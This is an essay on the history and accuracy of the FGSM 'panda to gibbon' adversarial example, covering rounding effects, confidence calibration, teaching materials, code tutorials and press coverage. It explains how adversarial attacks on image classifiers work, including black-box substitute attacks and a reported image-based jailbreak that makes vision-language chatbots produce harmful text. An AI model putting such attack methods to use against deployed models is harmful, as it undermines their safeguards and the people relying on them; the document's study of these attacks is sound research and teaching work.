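Elsayed and colleagues are right that, on the scale from −1 to 1, the change is smaller than 1/255 of the range, but saving the image would not necessarily erase it. Rounding erases only changes of less than half a level. It would turn a change of 0.89 into 1, so the saved panda would carry a slightly stronger perturbation than the original. Truncation drops everything after the decimal point, so a pixel raised from 100 to 100.89 would return to 100, but one lowered to 99.11 would become 99. This would leave the same pattern at about 56% of its strength, in a picture half a level darker overall. Zhu, Zhang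 and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, found attackers using both methods, along with a third that always rounds up.

The scale is uncertain. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced GoogLeNet, mentions "mean subtraction" but gives no range, and mean subtraction alone doesn't reveal one. Google's later code for the same family of networks, quoted in OpenVINO's *Converting TensorFlow-Slim Image Classification Model Library Models*, uses −1 to 1. OpenVINO's entry for a public release of GoogLeNet, *googlenet-v1-tf*, lists a mean of 127.5, the midpoint between 0 and 255, which fits the same scale. But Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* that there is no standard. They found that a later network, Inception v3, ran on −1 to 1 in one tool and on −0.5 to 0.5 in another. On the second scale, 0.007 would be 1.8 levels.

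The scale from −1 to 1 seems most likely, since it makes one grey level 0.0078, close to the caption's figure. Someone may have cut 0.0078 to three decimals instead of rounding it. On that scale, ordinary rounding would have preserved the change, and the remark in the KDnuggets article would be wrong. Bu and colleagues also read the caption this way, and count FGSM among the few attacks that saving barely affects. The remark would be right if the network had received values from 0 to 255 and the software had rounded them, but then .007 would be far smaller than the smallest bit. Neither the paper nor the article gives the scale, the method of saving or a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the printed panels, so we can't be sure whether the remark was right.

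The figure persuades people because they can check for themselves that the two pandas look alike. If saving the image erased the change, this check would be worthless, because GoogLeNet would label the printed right-hand panda the same as the left one. An attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file would fail for the same reason.

The article's definition also included the panda's two striking features. Goodfellow described adversarial examples as real examples, slightly modified, that make a classifier assign them to the wrong class with high confidence. Elsayed and colleagues use Goodfellow's broader definition, any input designed to cause a mistake, and say it is a common misunderstanding that the change must be imperceptible. If it had to be, no adversarial example could fool a person, because changing someone's judgement of an image means changing what they perceive.

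### Small changes that survive saving

Rounding does ruin some attacks. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, warns that a perturbation can fool a model with 32-bit inputs but be too small to represent in 8 bits. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that rounding affects the most refined attacks most because they look for the smallest change that works. They stop just across the boundary between two classes, and rounding can push the image back.

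Bu and colleagues found many users on the code-sharing site GitHub asking why their adversarial images stopped working after they saved them. They measured the effect of rounding by running 20 published attack tools and converting the results to whole grey levels. Fourteen of the tools then succeeded less often. One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, run with its default settings, fell from 100% to 10%, while FGSM with a large ε on handwritten digits went from 98.61% to 98.58%. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) reports the same contrast on small colour photographs. Rounding essentially undid Carlini and Wagner's attack, but FGSM with a limit of three grey levels still fooled the network on 82.8% of the images, because it moves every value by the full amount.

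Carlini and Wagner knew about the problem, so they counted an attack only if it still worked after rounding. When rounding spoiled an image, they changed one pixel value at a time until it fooled the network again, and this search never failed. Their results therefore show that changing pixels by one grey level can fool a network, whether or not the panda image still did so after rounding.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with 1,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. When the goal was to produce any wrong label, they succeeded on every photograph, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit file can hold. FGSM did equally well at this task, the one the panda illustrates. When the target was a label chosen at random, FGSM succeeded only 2% of the time, while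 Carlini and Wagner's method always worked.

They sum up the result by saying they can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by exactly one grey level, up for even values and down for odd ones, so 100 (01100100 in binary) becomes 101, and 101 becomes 100. But the average changes they report for chosen labels are larger, at 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a random target and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the hardest one. The claim is safest for attacks that, like the panda's, accept any wrong answer. The exaggeration is small, because even a change of 2.5 levels out of 255 is very hard to see.

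### What 99.3% measures

Many readers take the percentages to show how sure the network was. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) points out that the network was "less sure" of the real panda than of the false gibbon. The comparison accurately describes the outputs, but it is easy to read too much into it.

Odds make the two confidence scores easier to compare. A score of 99.3% for "gibbon" leaves 0.7% for everything else, so the odds are 0.993/0.007, or about 142 to 1. The odds for "panda" in the original photograph were about 1.4 to 1. Near 100%, a small change in percentage means a large change in odds. Rounding 99.3% to 99%, as the KDnuggets captions do, lowers the odds to 99 to 1.

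The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, shows how hard the perturbation had to push. If the other scores stay the same, adding 1 to a class's score adds exactly 1 to its log-odds. For a share p,

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A gibbon probability of 99.3% corresponds to log-odds of 4.95. The figure doesn't show the gibbon probability before the attack, but if it was 1%, the log-odds started at −4.60 and the perturbation raised them by about 9.55. That is an average of roughly 0.00006 for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Assuming a starting probability of 0.1% instead would raise the total shift only to about 11.9.

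The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the effect of truncation. The panda's score would have started 4.05 ahead of the gibbon's and finished at least 4.95 behind. If the gap changed at a constant rate, the gibbon's score passed the panda's before the perturbation reached half its strength. Truncation would have left about 56% of the perturbation, so GoogLeNet might still have classified the saved picture as a gibbon, but with far less than 99.3% confidence.

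Confidence scores are useful as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) explains the idea with a set of predictions made at 80% confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of them are correct. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the general form, in which Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence:

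$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid\hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Calibration describes a classifier's record over many images of a particular kind. A single picture can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, and neither can an attacker's pictures, because they aren't a representative sample. GoogLeNet labeled the original photograph in the famous figure "panda" with 57.7% confidence. If it was calibrated on ordinary photographs, it was wrong about 42% of the time at that level of confidence, so it was far from certain about the original photograph.

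Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found that calibration had worsened even as networks became more accurate. They also found, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, T, before softmax turns them into percentages. Engineers choose T using images kept out of training. The order of the scores stays the same, so every image keeps its predicted label and only the confidence changes.

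The panda image's 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" depends on the scale of the scores. With T = 2, it would fall to 92% if a single other class held the remaining 0.7%, or to 27% if that 0.7% were spread evenly over the other 999 classes. The label would still be "gibbon" in both cases. The value of 2 is invented, but the example shows that an equally successful attack could have a much lower confidence score in its caption.

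Newer networks don't all share the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time and had an average gap of 9.4 percentage points. A Vision Transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses no convolutions, was right 81.8% of the time and had a gap of 3.8 points. The current models tended to be underconfident on ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that recent networks, particularly those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

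Good calibration on ordinary photographs does little to ensure good calibration on other inputs. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites tests in which several popular methods of estimating uncertainty became much less reliable when the data differed from the training data. According to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), overconfidence can become more visible when images are corrupted or slightly perturbed. Deliberate attacks cause even greater problems. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes adversarial perturbations that drastically lowered a classifier's accuracy while its softmax percentages stayed high.

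Goodfellow argued in the KDnuggets article that linear models become too confident when they extrapolate far from their training data. He illustrated this by adding a perturbation to a picture of a car at strengths from −10 to 10. Far from the original, the scores followed straight lines, so one class's score rose further and further above the others, and softmax gave that class a percentage close to 100. Later work supports this part of his explanation. The 2025 review of calibration metrics cites research that identifies ReLU units as a core reason for high confidence far from the training data, and GoogLeNet uses these units throughout its convolutions.

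The explanation fits static better than it fits the panda, which differs from an ordinary photograph by only about one grey level. The 2014 paper argued that networks behave sensibly only in a very thin region of image space around the training data, so even a tiny step in the wrong direction leaves it. "Far" then has to mean far in the directions to which the network is sensitive, and that distance can't be judged from the size of the change or the look of the picture.

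## Lecture slides, textbooks and coding tutorials

Teachers were using the panda within about a year of the paper. Neill Patterson's slide deck *Adversarial Examples*, subtitled "In 15 minutes or less", was made for a 2015 seminar at the University of Toronto. Patterson explained that training uses gradients to change a network's weights, then used gradients to change an image's pixels instead, and showed the panda being classified as a gibbon. As a demonstration, the deck pairs the Toronto computer scientist Sanja Fidler with the label "fiddler crab".

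Patterson rounded the percentages to 58% and 99%, left out the "nematode" label and gave the step size as 0.07, ten times too large. The slide treats pixels as signed 8-bit integers, so one grey level is 1/2⁷, and the attack should stay just below that. But it gives 1/2⁷ as 0.08 instead of about 0.008. The decimal point is misplaced in both numbers, so the attack still appears to be just below one grey level. On the scale from −1 to 1 that this reasoning implies, 0.07 is about nine grey levels.

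Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* used the panda as its first illustration in March 2015, above the ostriches from Szegedy and colleagues. The post also pointed readers to a Stanford course assignment in which students fool a network. Some teachers copied the images from the post rather than the papers. Margaret Fleck's *Neural Nets 5*, a page of notes for a 2021 course at the University of Illinois, shows the panda and the ostriches and credits both to Karpathy's blog.

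Goodfellow spread the ideas behind the picture in a series of lectures. He gave *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* at Berkeley on 5 October 2016 and reused the title for an invited talk at a machine-learning workshop that year, a Stanford security seminar in January 2017 and a guest lecture in a Stanford course on 30 May 2017. He used many of the same slides in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, a workshop talk in September 2017.

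One of these slides compares three changes to an image, each with a length of 3.96 (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes). One changes the image's true class, a random one leaves the class unchanged, and the last produces an image that belongs to no class. Goodfellow remarked that 3.96 is small and that "we typically use 7". Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25, as in the 2014 experiments, gives a length of exactly 7. The panda's perturbation has a length of about 2.7 and is spread over 192 times as many values, so his usual attacks on digits were far easier to see.

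Another of Goodfellow's slides, with maps of how a classifier behaves along random directions, includes the line "Adversarial examples are not noise". Joy Arulraj's *Adversarial Training*, a 2019 lecture at Georgia Tech, credits Goodfellow and follows his slides almost one by one. The matching slide has the same title and the same credit to Goodfellow's collaborators, but it omits that line, which would have corrected the most common mistake in descriptions of the panda image, calling the perturbation noise.

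By 2018 the animals' names were familiar enough to use without the picture. Glickman and Protopapas's Harvard lecture *Adversarial Neural Networks* explained how an attacker can imitate a hidden model by sending it images and recording the labels it outputs, which in the lecture's diagram are "Panda", "Gibbon" and "Ostrich". In a 2021 lecture at the University of Washington, the attacker tries to raise the error on the label "Panda" so that the network outputs "anything but Panda". This describes the 2014 attack more accurately than many of the picture's captions do.

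Jia (2024) used the figure unusually carefully in *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a lecture at the University of Southern California. It appears three times, first as an example, then as one of several ways of attacking, and finally beside a full threat model, a description of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Here the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, can read the model's parameters and will accept any error. Jia then worked through FGSM on four numbers. If the gradient is 1.2, −2.8, 0 and 2.3, the changes that raise the score are ε, −ε, 0 and ε. The example shows that −2.8 and 1.2 lead to steps of the same size, and that a pixel with no effect on the score does not change.

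### The textbook figure

The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, reprints the figure with all its labels in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*. Regularisation means changing a learning method so that it makes fewer errors on new data, even if it does no better on the training data. The chapter covers adversarial training because it can reduce errors on ordinary test images. The authors mention computer security in half a sentence, calling it "beyond the scope of this chapter".

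They introduce the panda by asking whether networks that had begun to match people on some test sets understood the task as people do. One way to find out is to search for images the networks get wrong. The 2014 paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, more bluntly compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake elsewhere. Goodfellow and his colleagues were especially disappointed because many researchers used the distance between two pictures inside a network to measure how alike they look. The two pandas look the same to a person, but the network puts them in different classes.

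The textbook also describes a way to use adversarial examples to learn from unlabelled images. The model guesses a label, an algorithm finds a small perturbation that would change the guess, and training teaches the model to keep its original answer. Takeru Miyato and colleagues had called the perturbed images "virtual adversarial examples" in 2015. The method assumes that different classes lie on separate surfaces in the space of images, so a small change to an image should never move it from one class to another. The panda figure illustrates a network that violates this assumption. Goodfellow's lectures included results for the method on news stories, where it gave small but useful gains, lowering the error rate from 7.40% to 7.05%, and to 6.97% in combination with ordinary adversarial training.

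The textbook caption leaves out the original's remark about the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so readers don't learn what .007 means in grey levels. The caption also calls the added vector "imperceptibly small" but says its elements are the signs of the gradient, which are 1 or −1, so the vector is small only after it is multiplied by .007.

*Adversarial Training*, a 2025 set of study notes on this part of the book, gets the same point wrong in a table. It applies the label "nematode" to the static multiplied by 0.007, but the middle panel shows the static at full strength. Under the heading "Generated by ChatGPT", the notes add the security material that the textbook left out, such as stickers on traffic signs and glasses that fool face recognition.

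François Chollet used the panda to make a different point, that we shouldn't believe networks understand their inputs. He argued this in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog adapted from his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. His evidence includes the panda and some absurdly wrong captions. The panda supports the modest part of his claim, that the network sorts images differently from the way we do. It doesn't show what understanding is, or whether a network that resisted the attack would have it.

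The figure entered the medical literature in 2018, when the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprinted it with permission. The caption keeps the exact percentages, 57.7% and 99.3%, but calls GoogLeNet only "a network" and mentions neither the worm nor ε. It is probably enough to show radiologists that an invisible change can alter a classifier's output. But they can't learn from it that the attacker needed the network's parameters, which matters a good deal in judging the danger to a hospital.

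### The panda in code

The official FGSM tutorials for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits for building neural networks, both introduce the method with the panda, but their code attacks other images.

The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) uses "the famous FGSM panda example" to explain the symbols in the FGSM formula. The attack takes only a few lines of code, which apply the formula and then clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping matters more for images of digits than for a photograph, because a black background pixel is already at 0 and can only become lighter.

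Inkawhich attacked a small network that reads MNIST digits and measured its accuracy at seven values of ε. Without an attack, accuracy was 99.12%. An ε of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, reduced it only to 96.05%. At 0.15, where Inkawhich notes that the changes start to become evident, it was 71.08%. At 0.3, where the changes are obvious, it was 14.11%. The network withstands the "imperceptible perturbations" promised at the start of the tutorial quite well. If accuracy falls steadily between 0 and 0.05, an ε of 0.007 would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

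Some of Inkawhich's commentary doesn't match the printed results. He writes that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, 10% for ten digits, before ε reaches 0.3. He also gives the drop between ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.2 as 25%, but the output shows 22.5 percentage points. The text probably describes an earlier run. PyTorch last updated the page in January 2025, so beginners still see the panda there.

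TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* stays closer to the original panda figure. It presents the panda as "one of the most famous examples", then has readers attack a photograph of a Labrador with MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on ImageNet. They use ε values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. Because the inputs run from −1 to 1, these equal about 1.3, 13 and 19 grey levels, and the smallest is close to the value used for the panda. Readers also plot the signs of the gradient at full strength, which gives them every part of the panda figure with a dog in place of the panda. The latest run in the page's logs is dated 1 December 2025.

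TensorFlow's tutorial describes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) slightly inaccurately. In its explanation, the method finds how much each pixel contributes to the error and adds a perturbation "accordingly". FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and ignores its size, which the tutorial's code implements correctly. The tutorial also defines adversarial examples as indistinguishable to the human eye, but later includes a warning that larger perturbations are easier to identify.

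Neither tutorial can be used to check the panda result, because neither attacks the panda photograph or uses GoogLeNet. Readers who want to try the attack on a panda can use other sources, such as a notebook by the programmer Julia Evans.

The limits of these demonstrations led You, Tse and Zhao to build AdvEx, an interactive teaching tool described in *Panda or not Panda?* (2023). They credited the panda with the "birth of adversarial machine learning research", which overlooks the preceding decade of work on spam and malware. But they also criticised demonstrations like it. An earlier tool had put each altered image beside its original, and they point out that this doesn't work when the two look identical. The earlier tool used MNIST, where the changes are easy to see, and they worried that students would become too confident of spotting an attack. The same worry applies to the PyTorch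 tutorial.

Yuzhe You and colleagues interviewed three learners and three teachers before designing AdvEx, an interactive teaching tool. One teacher said that comparing images lets people see the differences from a human point of view but leaves it unclear why the model gets them wrong. The team also noted that an attack's success varies with the image, the network and the method, so a few examples can't show how it behaves in general. With AdvEx, students set the strength of an attack and see how it affects the accuracy of several networks, individual pictures, and the positions of a whole collection of images on a map of the network's internal representation. They can use FGSM or an attack that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The team found the tool highly effective in an evaluation with 12 novices and 7 experts or teachers. The group was small, but the design addresses gaps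 in the panda figure, which shows only one photograph, one network and one attack.

### What changed in the copying

Most copies tell the same basic story but leave out some of the details. The table compares the details that several versions give in their labels, captions or text. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (2026) is an explainer for people who work with data.

| Version | "Panda" | "Nematode" | "Gibbon" | Step size | Name for the perturbation |
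|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014 | 57.7% | 8.2% | 99.3% | .007 | "Imperceptibly small vector" |
| Goodfellow's popular article, 2015 | 60% | Missing | 99% | Missing | "Tiny adversarial perturbation" |
| Patterson, 2015 | 58% | Missing | 99% | 0.07 | "Worst-case pixel distortion" |
| *Regularization for Deep Learning*, 2016 | 57.7% | 8.2% | 99.3% | .007 | "Imperceptibly small vector" |
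| *Convolutional neural networks*, 2018 | 57.7% | Missing | 99.3% | Missing | "Carefully constructed noise" |
| *Adversarial Training*, 2025 | 57.7% | 8.2% | 99.3% | 0.007 | "Adversarial noise" |
| TDWI, 2026 | "High confidence" | Missing | "High confidence" | Missing | "Carefully calculated noise" |

Rounding the confidence scores does little harm, and neither does one blog's misprint of the panda's score as 59.7%. TDWI's claim that the original label had "high confidence" is more misleading, because GoogLeNet gave 42.3% to other classes. A reader who doesn't know this will imagine that the network switched from one certain answer to another. TDWI also wrongly dates the panda to 2013, the year Szegedy and colleagues posted their images that a network misclassified as ostriches.

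The word "noise" is more troublesome. Engineers use it loosely for any unwanted pattern, so "carefully constructed noise" is defensible. KDnuggets wrote only of how little noise the attack needed, and Fleck described the patterns as "fairly close to random noise", which is accurate only about their appearance. Dawani (2020), in *Hands-On Mathematics for Deep Learning*, went further, describing an altered image as the original with "negligible Gaussian noise", meaning random values drawn from a bell curve. Dawani opens the passage with much the same question as the 2016 textbook, whether networks have really caught up with people, but doesn't identify the picture in the diagram and so may not be describing the panda. The Gaussian explanation would be wrong for any adversarial example, because random changes of that size mostly cancel out.

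Some copies change the attack itself. Chollet wrote that adding a "gibbon" gradient to the panda makes the network answer "gibbon", and Karpathy had described the result as turning a panda into "any other class of choice". That would be a targeted attack, with a different formula:

$$x_{\text{untargeted}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,\text{panda})\big)$$

$$x_{\text{targeted}}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,\text{gibbon})\big)$$

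The researchers used the first version, which raises the error on "panda", whereas the second lowers the error on "gibbon". The 2019 course tutorial *Attacking Neural Networks* says FGSM is "often not very successful but was used for famous panda image". Carlini and Wagner's tests support this for attacks that aim for a chosen label, but it is too harsh for the panda attack, where any wrong label would do.

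Slides from the Interactive Audio Lab show an attacker repeatedly adjusting a perturbation until the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon". The 2014 figure follows with the comment "Yes, it's just that easy". The researchers used a simpler method for that figure, taking only one step.

The figure's layout, with a plus sign and an equals sign between three animal names, can also be misread as a sum of animals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) jokes about this in a summary, asking under the figure whether "panda" plus "nematode" equals "gibbon" and answering "Unlikely". Versions without the "nematode" label avoid this misreading, but they don't show that GoogLeNet also labeled the static.

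### Why the panda and not the ostriches

The ostrich images were better evidence than the panda. They came a year earlier, and there were several of them, all altered to be classified under the same chosen label. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, a set of reading notes from November 2014, quotes the caption's statement that the examples were "strictly randomly chosen", an assurance that the panda image lacked. Teachers rarely explain why they pick a picture, so the reasons that follow are mostly interpretation.

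The best-supported explanation for the figure's use in teaching is its formula for the attack, which is short enough to fit under the middle panel. Inkawhich introduces the figure to "extract some notation" before writing the code, and a student can program the attack in a few minutes. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used is slower and too long to describe in a caption.

The layout as a sum probably helped too. The plus and equals signs show how the panda images relate, while viewers of the ostrich figure, which also shows a perturbation, amplified ten times, need the caption to understand the columns. Other teachers have used the same layout with new pictures. A lecture at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, shows a cyclist plus .007 times a pattern equals a green traffic light. *Adversarial attacks and defenses*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, shows a cat, an amplified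 pattern and a cat that the network classifies as an iguana.

Almost every copy includes the percentages and the two main animals, even when it omits the worm and the step size. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that these are the parts people remember. Almost everyone can recognize a panda and see that the right-hand picture isn't a gibbon, even if they know little about gibbons. The percentages also show that the network becomes more confident when it gets the answer wrong, whereas the ostrich images have a single repeated label and no scores.

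The panda also benefited from timing and authorship. It was already in a textbook when the images of a pig classified as an airliner and a cat classified as guacamole appeared. Goodfellow co-wrote that textbook and was the field's busiest lecturer. In 2018 he explained that he was highlighting vision tasks because "they have nice pictures to put on a slide".

Teaching materials also use images other than the panda. Paul Hand's *Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, notes for a 2024 course at Northeastern University, begins with the Goodfellow example beside the ostriches, and the online textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* illustrates single-pixel attacks with a jellyfish that is classified as a bathtub. Citation counts can't measure how much more widely the panda is used, because researchers cite the 2014 paper for FGSM, adversarial training or the linear explanation without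 reprinting the figure, and most slides and tutorials that do reprint it are not in citation indexes.

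## News articles and institutional publications

Goodfellow also used the panda to argue that adversarial examples are a matter of AI safety. On 24 February 2017, he and five others, including the security researcher Nicolas Papernot, published the OpenAI post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*. They describe the panda figure in one sentence and call such inputs "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers can work on now. They explain that people who think about AI safety usually have harder problems in mind, such as how to ensure that systems far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that much simpler algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended.

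The panda image is good evidence for that last claim, since nobody at Google meant GoogLeNet to respond to faint static. It is weaker evidence about the harder problem, which is what a system might do on its own. GoogLeNet mislabelled the panda only because someone had computed a perturbation to make it do so.

### From a file to a printer to a road

OpenAI moves from the panda to a road sign within a few lines. It calls the approach "quite robust" because adversarial examples can still fool a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. In its example, a classifier labels a washing machine a "safe", as in a strongbox. OpenAI then warns that attackers could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign.

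The panda's perturbation was a list of numbers fed straight into the network. It may not have survived saving to an ordinary image file, and a change of about one grey level is unlikely to survive a printer, room lighting and a phone camera, which all shift colours by more than that. The washing machine example comes from a separate experiment with printed pictures, so it isn't evidence that the panda attack is robust. According to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*, the printed pictures fooled an algorithm up to 97% of the time.

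The stop sign example was a conjecture that OpenAI's authors took from an earlier paper by Papernot and others, who had fooled a classifier with altered pictures of road signs. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, a feature from 2016 or later, reports that the researchers thought an attacker might use such a picture against a car by feeding it into the vision system, bypassing the camera, or by putting the pattern on the sign itself. Stickers and paint also lack the panda image's most striking property, which is that people can't see the alteration.

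Goodfellow had been more cautious in an interview for *Learning Securely*, a 2016 article in Communications of the ACM on the same research. According to the article, it was unclear whether anyone could use such examples against real cars. Goodfellow advised the designers of self-driving cars to assume that one subsystem might fail completely, and to build in several others that an attacker couldn't compromise at the same time.

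The second half of OpenAI's post covers how to attack a network without seeing inside it, which the panda figure can't show. The panda attack needed GoogLeNet's gradient, but hiding the gradient fails as a defence. The post uses the example of a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture slightly changes these percentages, and the gradient tells the attacker which changes favour "cat". Suppose the engineers make the classifier output only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture then usually has no visible effect on the output, so the attacker can't tell which changes favour "cat".

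A classifier that hides its gradient still mislabels every picture it mislabelled before, and an attacker only has to find one. The attacker can train a substitute network on the classifier's labels and make pictures that fool the substitute, many of which will also fool the original. The researchers found that adversarial training and defensive distillation, the two best defences they knew of, both worked partly by hiding the gradient, although nobody had designed them to. Pictures made to fool another network often worked against a network with one of these defences when a direct attack failed.

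### The panda in the press

*Fooling the machine*, in Popular Science, opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof when the people watching reacted. The pictures that follow include a building and a school bus that a network labels "ostrich", and the panda, whose caption mentions only "light distortion". The article also gives success rates for attacks, which most later articles lack. Attackers who changed an image by 4% succeeded 97% of the time, and a team that didn't know how its target worked still succeeded up to 84.24% of the time.

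It also quotes a sceptic, the Columbia University security researcher Allison Bishop. Bishop pointed out that an attacker who can bypass a car's camera does not need a subtle perturbation and can feed the car a picture of a different sign. Bishop also doubted that the low-resolution cameras in cars of the time would pick up slight distortions painted on a real sign.

The magazine is less reliable on defences. It credits Goodfellow with making attacks more than 90% less effective by training networks on altered images labelled as fakes. The reduction in the 2014 paper was 80%, and the altered digits kept their correct labels, so an altered 4 was still labelled as a 4.

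Louise Matsakis used the panda to define adversarial examples in a Wired article dated 20 December 2017. Slashdot quoted the passage in *Researchers Fooled a Google AI Into Thinking a Rifle Was a Helicopter* (2017). Matsakis describes adversarial examples as optical illusions that make computers do things like mistake a panda for a gibbon. She admits that this "may seem low stakes", and in the same sentence turns to a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The passage mentions spam filters last, although they are the only one of its examples in which real adversaries had been using such tricks for years.

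Much of the discussion under Slashdot's post is about cars and road signs rather than the panda. One reader suggested making vandalism of street signs a felony, and another replied that people have always been able to take down one sign and put up another.

Wired's article described an attack on Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Morris (2017) reported in Fortune that the students, without access to the system's code, made the service label a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter, and skiers as a dog. This is much closer to what an outside attacker faces than the panda example is, and the attack sounds dangerous without an analogy.

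MIT Technology Review's *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* (2019) reverses the usual order by starting with stop signs, cancer diagnosis and stickers that steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic, then presenting the panda as "a classic example" of how the trick works. The article shows two different pandas. The 2014 figure appears partway down, credited to Goodfellow and colleagues. The diagram at the top has the same layout, with a panda plus noise producing a panda that the machine classifies as a gibbon, but its photograph is credited to Gabriele Gherardi on Flickr.

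The article names no network and gives no scores for Gherardi's photograph, so there is no evidence that anyone ran the attack on it. The diagram is probably just an illustration, and by 2019 any photograph of a panda could apparently stand in for the original. An attack on Gherardi's photograph would very likely succeed, but the network would not necessarily mislabel it as "gibbon".

MIT Technology Review also offers an explanation of the panda that goes beyond its evidence. It argues that the network isn't misbehaving, because it has found a pixel pattern that was much more common in its gibbon photographs than in its panda photographs. The research behind this explanation used altered pictures of dogs that a classifier took for cats, and the article reports no test on pandas or on GoogLeNet. According to the article, attackers could manipulate an ordinary model 95% of the time and one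 trained only on the more meaningful patterns 50% of the time.

The technology journalist Ben Dickson published an explainer on the blog TechTalks on 15 July 2020, and The Next Web reprinted it nine days later as *What is adversarial machine learning?* Dickson opens with the two pandas side by side and remarks that the network had, "oddly enough", more confidence in the gibbon. The article names GoogLeNet, which few popular accounts do. Dickson then gives a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle as a funny or embarrassing case, and the stop sign as a potentially harmful one.

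Dickson describes the method as trial and error, in which an attacker adjusts some pixels, checks the confidence scores and tries again. Some attackers work like this when they can see only a network's outputs, but the panda attack involved no such search. Dickson's sample scores, 90% for "panda", 50% for "gibbon" and 15% for "black bear", don't fit GoogLeNet either, because they add up to 155% rather than 100%.

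Nature's *AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?* (25 July 2024) is about chatbots, but it opens with the panda image as what "could be artificial intelligence's most famous failure". Unusually, it brings up the stop-sign story only to dismiss it. Researchers once worried that a subtly altered sign could make a self-driving car crash, but according to the article these worries "never materialized outside the laboratory". Nicholas Frosst, who worked on adversarial examples at Google before co-founding the AI company Cohere, points out that anyone who wants to confuse a driverless car can take the stop sign down. The Slashdot reader had made nearly the same point seven years earlier. Frosst thinks the panda still shows that a neural network is doing something very different from what people do.

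Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models*, by Sandrine Ceurstemont, came out in 2024 or later. It mentions the panda and the stop sign in a single sentence as two well-known cases. The article also describes how a team including Ashwinee Panda optimised the pixels of "a classic panda image" to make chatbots that accept pictures produce derogatory text. The altered image also made three such models more likely to answer other harmful requests, including one for instructions related to murder. Ceurstemont doesn't say whether the team used the photograph from 2014.

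Here the panda picture itself leads to the harmful output, rather than standing in for a more dangerous error that readers have to imagine.

The older use continues. TDWI opened its explainer with the panda in May 2026 and said the discovery "opened a field", although the work on spam filters came earlier.

### Defence and policy reports

John Launchbury used the panda to argue for a different kind of AI. He directed the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) sets out his view of the field as three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand, as in tax software. The second is statistical learning, including neural networks, which he calls "spreadsheets on steroids". The third would be systems that build models to explain what they perceive and can give reasons for their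 answers.

Launchbury uses the panda as one of three pieces of evidence that the second wave isn't enough. He first shows a photograph that a network captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", a caption no person would have given it. He then shows the panda, under a heading about how attackers can exploit flaws in such systems. His last example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive within a day because Twitter users fed it offensive messages. Launchbury explains better than most journalists that an engineer worked out the panda image's distortion from the network's calculations. But the panda only shows a weakness in one second-wave system. It gives no reason to think that a system with explanatory models would resist the same attack, and nobody had built one to test.

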